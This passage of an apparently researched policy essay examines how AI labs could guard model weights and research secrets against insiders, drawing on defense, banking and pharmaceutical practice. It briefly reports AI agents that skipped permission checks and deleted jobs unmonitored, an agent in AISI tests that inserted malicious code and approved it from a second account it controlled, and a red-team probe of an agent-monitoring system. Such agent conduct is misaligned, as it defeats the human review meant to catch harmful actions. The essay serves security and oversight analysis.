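These controls make it harder for contractors to do their work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, wrote in a memo that they made it difficult to share critical information with industry. Her solution was to let some companies see more, provided they were working on at least 15 special access programs. One aim was to let corporate officers see enough to meet their legal duties, so some executives had evidently been responsible for work they weren't allowed to see.

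The government has also had problems from sharing both too little and too much. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had failed to combine what each knew before the 2001 attacks, and it urged them to replace "need to know" with a culture of sharing. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a widely shared network, few of which are likely to have been relevant to Manning's job.

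### Banks, hedge funds and drug companies

A bank's *information barrier* separates staff who advise companies on takeovers from traders who could profit from the news. Compliance officers can let a trader across the barrier for a particular deal, but they record the trader's name and restrict what he or she may buy or sell. The barrier is meant mainly to protect clients and other investors, so it does little to stop rogue trading.

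Dividing up information can even help a rogue trader. Jérôme Kerviel rarely faced the same checker twice, so each checker had less chance of noticing the pattern.

Many large hedge funds split their traders into teams that keep their strategies from one another, while central risk managers watch everyone's positions. A trader who leaves can then reveal one team's methods but not the whole firm's. The teams waste some effort solving the same problems, but because they work independently, they are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. An AI lab that puts most of its computing power into one flagship model benefits much less from this independence.

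Citadel compartmentalized access, so Yihao Pu could take the alpha data he needed for his work but not the source code. Sergey Aleynikov, by contrast, had access to all of Goldman's high-frequency trading code.

Drug companies commonly grant access project by project, but many methods are useful to every project. Yu Xue, for example, could take GSK's standard procedures along with documents on her own project. A company can restrict data on one antibody fairly easily, but it can't hide its general purification methods from the scientists who need them for their work.

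Drug development restricts information most strictly in *blinded* clinical trials, where neither the patients nor the doctors treating them know who is getting the drug. The purpose is to keep that knowledge from biasing the results, not to prevent theft. In many large trials, an independent committee can see the data and recommend stopping if the drug seems to be harming people. An AI lab could use a similar arrangement for its secret projects.

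### Why do AI researchers want to see so much?

A training run can go wrong because of bad data, a mistake in the code, a faulty chip or a badly chosen setting. An engineer who can look at only one of these may spend days checking it when the fault is in another. Engineers can have the same problem when a finished model behaves strangely, since the cause could lie anywhere in its training.

Other kinds of research need the model's *internals*, meaning its weights and the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. *Fine-tuning*, or further training to change how a finished model behaves, alters the weights. *Interpretability* researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, so they have to record the intermediate values and change some of them to see what happens.

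Ideas from one team also improve another's work. The *transformer*, the design behind most leading language models, came out of Google research on machine translation in 2017. If Google had let only translation researchers know about it, progress on other language tasks would probably have been slower. But Google published the design, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it, so openness can also help a company's competitors.

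None of this means that researchers need their own copy of a flagship model. People often speak of "access to the model" as if it were one thing, but there are at least four:

| Access | What the person can do | Who needs it | What they could carry off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Ask questions and run tests | Most staff | Answers, and knowledge of what the model can do |
| Code | Read and change the software that trains or runs models | Many engineers and researchers | Algorithmic secrets |
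| Internals through a controlled interface | Run experiments and fine-tuning on a model that stays on the lab's servers | Interpretability, safety and training staff | Results, and whatever data the interface returns |
| A copy of the weights | Run or alter the model anywhere | Probably a few people who store and move models | The whole model |

Controlled interfaces already exist outside the labs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, lets academics inspect and alter the internals of large open-weight models on its computers. OpenAI has also let customers fine-tune some of its models without giving them the weights. An interface needs to limit what it returns, because enough raw data about a model's internals could amount to a partial copy of the model. Using an interface also slows down anyone whose experiment its designers did not foresee.

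Suppose one employee in 1,000 intends to steal. If 2,000 people can copy the weights, the chance that at least one of them is a thief is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. If only 50 can, the chance is about 5%. That 5% understates the risk from a spy working for a state, who would try to get one of those 50 jobs. But the lab could vet and watch 50 people far more closely than 2,000.

The same limit can't work for ideas, because an engineer has to understand a training method to improve it.

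### What the labs have changed

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, called a *monorepo*, and the repository's openness worried staff, according to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne carried. Reuters' sources also said OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code storage service, and in Slack, a messaging program. Some employees feared that a motivated person could find crucial information there.

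OpenAI replied that the monorepo does not contain all its code, critical details of its models or their weights. The company and one of Reuters' sources both said it had restricted access to sensitive work. This is compatible with the staff's complaints, because they go back to before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and most of the code could have been widely readable while the most important parts were not. It isn't public which training methods are now behind the stricter controls.

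Keeping connected programs in one repository, called a monorepo, lets an engineer change several at once. But GitHub grants read access to a whole repository, not to individual directories (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). A company can require a colleague to review each change, but that doesn't limit who can read the code. To let staff read one project but not another, the company has to put the two in different repositories.

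The shared repository also makes each employee's account more valuable to an outsider. In 2026 researchers at the security start-up Hacktron reached OpenAI's monorepo through an employee's account less than 72 hours after finding their first flaw. They proposed one harmless code change, stopped without reading OpenAI's source code, and told the company, which fixed its part of the problem within about 14 hours.

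OpenAI has also tried compartments. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while the company was developing o1, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared office space. One person told the newspaper that at first people had access to either everything or nothing, but the company later got better at giving them only the parts they needed.

OpenAI also now closes off some areas of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and separates private and public meeting rooms into zones with different access rules, according to Constantin, who summarizes a later Financial Times report. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic says it uses strict access controls but gives few details.

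Closed areas protect against overheard conversations and curious colleagues only if organizations also control the rooms inside them. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter limits on what AI employees can access after prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan over a recorder in an OpenAI conference room.

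Google DeepMind has concentrated on limiting what leaves the company. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that, besides the six-month embargo on some papers, researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. The newspaper's sources said the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. Withholding those ideas protects trade secrets, but withholding unflattering results mainly protects Google's reputation and could keep outsiders from learning about a model's weaknesses.

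### What changes when an AI assistant does the searching?

A messy archive used to offer some protection even when its access rules did not, because an employee looking for secrets in an unfamiliar project had to know where to look or ask someone. A person who could read and understand 500 lines of code an hour would need 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, to read a repository of 10 million lines.

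An AI assistant can search the same repository in minutes, explain what it finds and connect it with documents elsewhere. Reuters' sources said the monorepo's complexity may have deterred some would-be attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it. Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to learn about executives' meetings with Saudi ministers.

An AI assistant can expose secrets without breaking any rule. If it can read whatever its user can read, it makes old mistakes in permissions much more serious. A folder the company forgot to restrict five years ago was safe as long as nobody came across it, but the assistant may bring it up in answer to an ordinary question. If the assistant has wider access than its user, the compartments stop working altogether.

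Assistants can also combine facts that reveal little on their own. Because of this kind of risk, US rules let the government classify a collection of facts even when none of them is classified individually. A lab might let many people see the size of its chip orders, the names of its experiments and the staff assigned to each. An assistant that puts these together could describe the plan for the next model.

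Plumb quotes the security adviser Erik Avakian, who wants companies to give each AI agent its own identity, permissions that expire quickly and access to as little code as possible. That would limit the damage an agent could do, but a coding assistant is most useful when it can see how the parts of a system fit together. Engineers want broad access for the same reason.

### How much speed do compartments cost?

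Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. His statement describes their incentives well, but it doesn't show that every restriction slows a lab significantly.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered kept secret during World War II. He found that secrecy kept the technology out of public view, but also reduced later inventions that built on it and made inventions harder to turn into products. Contigiani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their research on stronger legal protection for employers.

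Sharing early also has drawbacks. For *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani (2015) ran a contest in which programmers worked on a biology problem. Those who could see one another's unfinished solutions improved the best existing approaches efficiently, but they experimented less and explored a narrower range of ideas. A lab might therefore want a few teams to work separately at the start of a project and share their results later.

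None of these studies measured compartments inside a company, and there seems to be no published estimate of how much they slow an AI lab's research. A rough calculation still shows why the type of access matters. Suppose strict compartments for ideas slow research by 10%, so that a year's work takes about 1.3 months longer. If a theft would erase a four-month lead, the compartments are worth the delay only if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by about 33 percentage points, which few labs could believe.

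Keeping the weights on a few controlled systems might slow research by 0.5%, or about two days a year. That would be worth doing if it reduced the chance of theft by at least 1.5 percentage points. Both slowdowns are guesses, and the calculation counts only the lab's lead. Including the harm a thief could do with a dangerous model would strengthen the case for both measures, especially for protecting the weights.

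DePue's argument is therefore much stronger against strictly compartmentalizing ideas than against limiting the copying of model weights. Groves relaxed security when it threatened the work. He cleared Oppenheimer despite a security officer's suspicions about his Communist ties, because speed was "paramount" and he considered Oppenheimer essential.

### Can staff warn about a project they can't see?

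Compartments can also hide dangers from the people best placed to notice them. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* that staff at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, or that water made this more likely. The Army had not told them because they supposedly didn't need to know.

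A visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed the problem, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it. Feynman told the officers in charge that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how the material behaved. The Army agreed to tell them.

Secrecy also limited objections to the bomb itself. In 1945 Szilard circulated a petition within the project against using it, but most of the workforce did not know what they were building. One complaint inside the project was that scientists could not discuss the issues with one another, so they could not form sound opinions or record a joint recommendation. Mistakes that the experts saw at the time could go officially unrecognized.

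AI labs have the same problem if a small team trains a model that colleagues know nothing about. The team has the strongest incentive to think its project is going well, and outsiders can't ask for tests of a model they have never heard of. OpenAI's staff could complain about the monorepo partly because they could see how much it exposed.

A 2013 Department of Defense instruction requires that qualified staff who audit, investigate or oversee special access programs be treated as having a need to know. However, an official who controls access still decides when they need it and how much is enough. A frontier AI lab could adopt the principle without that discretion by giving an independent safety group the right to learn of every major training run and see its test results.

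That group would be an attractive target for spies, because its members would know about every project. But they would need test results, training plans and the chance to question the model far more often than a copy of its weights. A lab can therefore tightly restrict access to the weights and still keep its safety staff informed. It would have more trouble hiding its training methods from them, because those methods may be causing a dangerous behavior.

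Access is also of little use if staff don't know whom they may tell. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) connects OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers to the question of independent testing. A lab that gives its safety group wide access could avoid some of these disputes by writing down in advance which findings the group may take to the board, an outside tester or the government.

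## Which controls from the older sectors would work at an AI lab?

Banks, drug companies and defense contractors restrain their staff in many ways besides limiting what they can see. Knowing how well AI labs already protect their models helps in deciding which of these controls the labs should copy.

### Where the labs stand

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

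| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget of the attack | Insiders to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | None |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | None |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Employees acting for themselves or a rival |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Up to $10 million | Employees whom a state has bribed or pressured |
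| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | The same, plus agents placed years in advance |

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully" at level 3. Whether they fully meet level 3 matters because it is the first level meant to stop an ordinary dishonest employee.

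Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. An outside review could miss controls that a company keeps secret, but it could also miss weaknesses. Anthropic concedes most of the point in its own documents.

### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten controls on the weights of its more capable models. Five of them mainly stop outsiders who pretend to be staff or infect their computers:

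- Staff log in with physical security keys.
- Only devices that the company has approved can reach systems holding weights.
- Only approved software can run on employees' devices.
- Staff with special privileges must log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations.

The other five controls also restrain genuine employees. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights. The company limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, blocks storage of weights outside its security perimeter, separates networks of different sensitivity, and collects logs in one place, where it uses software to check them for unusual activity.

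Anthropic does not expect these controls to stop "sophisticated insiders", which the report defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, this exception covers most of the people best placed to steal a model, including any whom a foreign state has recruited.

The company's second report, in August, listed the same ten controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary, Anthropic removed its caveats on six of them from the public version without saying which six. Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers.

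Anthropic recommends that the industry reach a point where theft of model weights would add no significant risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. The blogger thezvi quotes this recommendation in a review titled *Anthropic Risk Report*. The review welcomes the company's openness but calls its present weight security "No good", partly because Anthropic's August report revealed an unreleased model more capable than any it sells.

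### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose employees run the computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, argues that a lab's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its own set of safety rules, to protect against corporate espionage teams. According to the post, these include teams at the hosting companies, which Anthropic probably could not stop.

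Whether Anthropic's promise covers cloud companies' employees depends on the meaning of "insider". A cloud engineer with lasting access to machines that process weights seems to fit Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider, so the promise would not cover that engineer. But one can also read the policy as treating cloud companies as vendors. Anthropic would then have to show how it meets its own standard on their computers.

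The first reading would leave a strange gap, because Google and Microsoft also build competing models. Defense contractors don't have to settle the question, because a supplier needs its own clearance before it can receive classified information. A lab could get some of the same protection through contracts that require its hosts to restrict and log their own staff's access and let outsiders test whether they do. According to the same commentator, the August report predicts that the problem will grow as labs rent computers from more providers with uneven security.

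### Approval by a second person

Segregation of duties forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Leeson had to do neither at Barings. At Société Générale, a team that had no part in checking Kerviel's trades asked the questions that exposed him. Nobody can count the frauds that segregation prevents, because a trader who sees no way to hide a loss may never attempt fraud.

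The nearest equivalent at a lab to the older sectors' controls is *two-person authorization*, a rule that a sensitive action needs a second person's approval. A lab can apply the rule to copying weights, changing a training run or switching off a safeguard. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to storage with sensitive weights required approval from more than one person, and Anthropic announced a two-person authorization system in May 2025.

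The rule fails if the second person stops reading, as the SEC says happened at Two Sigma. Some evidence suggests this could happen at a lab. Anthropic's engineers use a programming agent called Claude Code, which usually needs its user's approval to run a command the user has not already allowed. The February report says this review appears weak even against commands that are only superficially relevant to the task, probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious and grow careless. Most users also approve code changes automatically. Approving a colleague's request is a different task, but someone who has approved hundreds of requests in a row will probably not read the next one closely.

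Two-person authorization should be rare enough that people take it seriously. The person asking shouldn't choose who approves, because insiders sometimes have help from inside the company. Pu got files from a colleague at Citadel, and Yu Xue's group included a second scientist at GSK.

AI agents add a problem that banks did not have when they designed their rules. The August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, which skipped the usual permission checks because of outdated instructions. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, and Anthropic noticed only because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm it, because it had no monitoring records. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident.

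If one person can direct a dozen agents, a second agent's approval adds little protection. During tests by AISI in July 2026, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used another account it controlled to approve the change. A lab has to make sure that two people have agreed, and an approval from a second account doesn't prove that.

### Mandatory leave

Banks make traders take unbroken leave to expose frauds that need daily upkeep, like Kerviel's. There seems to be no good count of how many frauds this has exposed, but the idea is plausible and the leave costs little.

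At a lab, mandatory leave could expose continuing sabotage, such as someone repeatedly adjusting a training run and explaining away the results. A colleague who took over for two weeks might ask why the adjustments were necessary. Leave would do almost nothing against theft of weights or ideas, because the thief doesn't have to do anything more once the copy is made. Ding's uploads, for example, could have stayed in his personal account while he was on leave.

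No leading lab appears to have announced a mandatory leave rule. For it to work, the lab would have to suspend the employee's accounts and stop any agents running under them. Otherwise, the employee's work could continue as usual during the leave.

### Limits on outgoing data

Trading firms have used these limits with mixed results. The limits did not stop Agrawal at Société Générale or Pu at Citadel, but Goldman used its transfer records to identify Aleynikov within weeks.

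The same control should work better for weights because they are so large. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave sensitive systems, and OpenAI has said that its research systems can send data only to approved destinations. A one-terabyte model takes 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second but about three months at one megabit a second. That is most of the average lead that closed models have over open ones, and it gives the security team far more time to notice the transfer.

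A lab can't cut off its models completely, since it has to send answers to customers, but those answers are small. A server that handles 100 customers at once, and sends each one 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token, needs to send only 20 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte would take more than a year and a half to send. A limit on outgoing data is more of a nuisance when staff have a good reason to move a whole model, for example to a new data center, but those transfers should be uncommon enough for a second person to check each one properly.

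It offers no protection for algorithmic secrets.

### Splitting the work among teams

Citadel kept its source code from Pu by compartmentalizing access. A lab can assign data, training code and testing to separate teams, and OpenAI has done some of this for secret projects. Anthropic does something similar with computers by separating its networks.

Dividing work among employees protects a drug's recipe better than it protects a trained AI model. A drug company can split up manufacturing so that no single worker knows the whole process, and the finished drug doesn't contain the full recipe. Model weights combine everyone's work in one set of files, so anyone who copies those files gets the model without needing to understand how it was made. Splitting up the teams can still protect the methods, but it is the control most likely to slow research. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity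 Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen made a similar point about stronger security in general. She said it would require labs to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, which could slow model development.

### Continuous vetting and foreign contacts

Continuous vetting is too new for anyone to know how much spying it has stopped. A lab could buy repeated commercial checks of public records, but the results might be less informative than in defense. An engineer with millions of dollars in company stock is unlikely to have unpaid debts on record, and no database would show an attractive offer from a foreign start-up.

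Requiring staff to report foreign contacts at least targets the right event, though Benjamin Bishop, the contractor in Hawaii, lied about his. The rule probably works best for honest people who get an odd approach and aren't sure what to do.

For that purpose, a lab should ask staff about approaches from people who may want to recruit or pressure them, but not about most of their relatives and friends. Staff should report approaches such as a stranger's offer of paid consulting, an invitation to an all-expenses-paid conference or a threat against a family member. If 1,500 foreign staff each had to list 20 close contacts, security staff would have 30,000 names and little idea which mattered.

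No lab has published a detailed rule on either matter. Counterintelligence staff at OpenAI and Anthropic may well have introduced some version of both.

### Exit reviews

In an *exit review*, the employer checks what a departing employee has recently copied, sent or printed, recovers their devices, and reminds them what they may not take. Trading firms have caught people this way, though usually after the person had left. Such a review could have found Ding's uploads before he left Google.

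xAI's complaint against Xuechen Li suggests that it did review what he had copied, and OpenAI says it traced more than 100 files to the employee who returned to Apple. Both accounts are allegations, and neither company has described its routine for ordinary departures.

The search would have had to go back 19 months to find everything Ding took. A review can also deter carelessness, but it doesn't protect information that people remember.

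### What the controls would cost

These estimates are for a lab with 5,000 staff, 1,000 of them researchers. The assumptions are guesses, and a person-year is 2,000 hours.

| Control | Assumption | Person-years per year |
|---|---|---|
| Second approval for access to weights | 5,000 requests, 10 minutes each | 0.4 |
| Second approval for everyday research | Five requests per researcher per day, 5 minutes each | 52 |
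| Mandatory leave | Two weeks of cover for 50 people | 2, mostly for leave they would take anyway |
| Limits on outgoing data | Ten engineers to run them | 10 |
| Splitting research methods among teams | Research slows by 10% | 100 |
| Continuous vetting | 100 alerts, two days each | 0.8 |
| Reports of suspicious approaches | 250 reports, half a day each | 0.5 |
| Lists of all foreign contacts | 30,000 names, one hour each | 15 |
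| Exit reviews | 750 departures, two days each | 6 |

Approval for weights, limits on outgoing data and exit reviews would together take about 16 person-years, or 0.3% of the lab's staff time. This would look like a large burden only if the estimates were about ten times too low. Everyday approvals and split teams take far more time because they interrupt research.

The table leaves out some drawbacks that are hard to count, such as an engineer quitting over an intrusive question. These are probably largest for vetting and contact reports, which appear to take little staff time.

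### When discovery comes too late

Most bank controls are designed to find a problem while the bank can still limit the damage. If Barings had discovered Leeson's losses at the end of 1994, when they were about £200 million, it would have avoided more than three-quarters of the eventual loss. Société Générale closed Kerviel's position in three days. Genentech went to court before JHL could sell any copied drugs.

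When someone steals model weights, most of the loss occurs as soon as the copy is complete. A lab that discovers the theft the next morning is better off than one that discovers it a year later, because it can help police catch the thief and warn others about what the model can do. But it can't recall the copies the way a bank can close a rogue trader's position.

Exit reviews and audits are much less useful for protecting model weights than they are in the older sectors, because they usually happen after the theft. Requiring a second person's approval is more useful, because it happens before anyone gets access. Limits on outgoing data help partly by giving the other controls time to work.

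Defense is a closer parallel to an AI lab than finance is, because a stolen missile design, like stolen model weights, can't be taken back. Defense contractors rely more than banks on preventing access, through clearances, closed networks and guarded rooms. These measures cost more than a bank's and still sometimes fail, as the Chung and Mak cases showed.

### Who makes a lab pay for security?

Banks and defense contractors adopted some of these controls under outside pressure. The FSA fined UBS after Adoboli's losses, and a regulator can, as a last resort, stop a bank from doing business. A contractor must run an insider threat program to keep its clearance, and it would lose its customer without that clearance. Drug companies face less outside pressure to keep secrets, and protect them mostly because they would bear the loss from a leak.

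A lab would also lose money if someone stole its best model, so it has a financial reason to protect the weights. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, such as those whose computers a thief attacked with it, and the lab has little financial reason to spend money preventing that harm.

Anthropic's customers have little reason to demand that it protect Claude from theft. Businesses often want their suppliers to meet general security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and Anthropic says it has tried to align its security program with both. But those customers care most about their own data. A bank that uses Claude to summarize contracts suffers no obvious harm when someone copies Claude.

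California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the computers they run on. Trade secret law also gives labs a reason to take reasonable precautions. But none of these laws prescribes two-person authorization, a limit on outgoing data or any particular level on RAND's scale.

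### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

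Banks have a similar arrangement, in which managers run the controls, separate staff test them, and auditors report to the board. The design is sensible, but Barings' internal auditors warned about Leeson in 1994 and the bank did nothing. The committee in the fourth layer is meant to prevent such inaction, but it will work only if its members are willing to overrule the people running the company.

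The accord is also aimed mainly at misbehaving models. Its controls cover what models can do, whether they are aligned, and whether they hack into other systems. Companies could easily have the same auditors check who can copy the weights, but nothing in Mascellino's account suggests that they agreed to do so.

The AI standards accord signed by top tech firms creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they can't inspect one another's access logs. The vice president praised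 the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

According to the text, though, it may make sense to turn the steps into laws and regulations over time.

### Should the controls be mandatory?

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". The best argument for her view is that a theft from a lab could harm third parties. In a recent example from Faisal, leading AI companies made discoveries that threaten some of the encryption protecting the world economy. If a hostile state stole those discoveries, the victims would include millions of people who have never dealt with a lab.

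Competition strengthens the argument for common rules, because a lab that slows its research to protect its models may lose ground to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to be careful. Such rules remove that disadvantage among the companies they can reach.

Voluntary standards are also easy to relax. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls its models required. The company later dropped the lists, which it had found "overly rigid". It may have been right, but a bank can't drop its regulator's rules because it finds them too rigid. thezvi expects labs to modify or ignore their own thresholds if a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless.

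The same episode also supports the case against writing particular controls into law. Security changes quickly, and such a law could force labs to maintain outdated controls while attackers try something else. Detailed rules may be easier for a giant company to follow than for a new one.

Another objection is that mandatory rules could make companies less candid. Anthropic disclosed more than it had to when it published its account of the unmonitored agents and many other embarrassing failures. If each admission might bring a fine, its lawyers would have good reason to remove the most useful pages. Aviation regulators deal with this problem by protecting people who voluntarily report many kinds of mistakes, and a law on AI security could do something similar.

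Trump objects to slowing AI down. He said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle" the technology, and he sees AI as a race with China that has no second place. Rugaber and colleagues also quote the engineering professor Shri Narayanan, who thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety and security. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagrees and wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives unsafe decisions.

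The objection about speed is strong against rules that would divide up research or bring every lab to level 5, because these might take years and slow the work a great deal. It applies much less to requiring a second approval for access to weights and limiting outgoing data, since Anthropic has done both since 2025 and still has some of the best models in the world. It is also hard to argue that weak protection helps America win a race with China if China is the most likely to steal an American model.

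A narrow law could require those two controls, along with prompt, confidential reports of thefts and regular attempts by outsiders to defeat the protections. Outside testing matters because a company can have a control and still not know whether it works. In early 2026, an employee of METR spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about, only some of which it has fixed.
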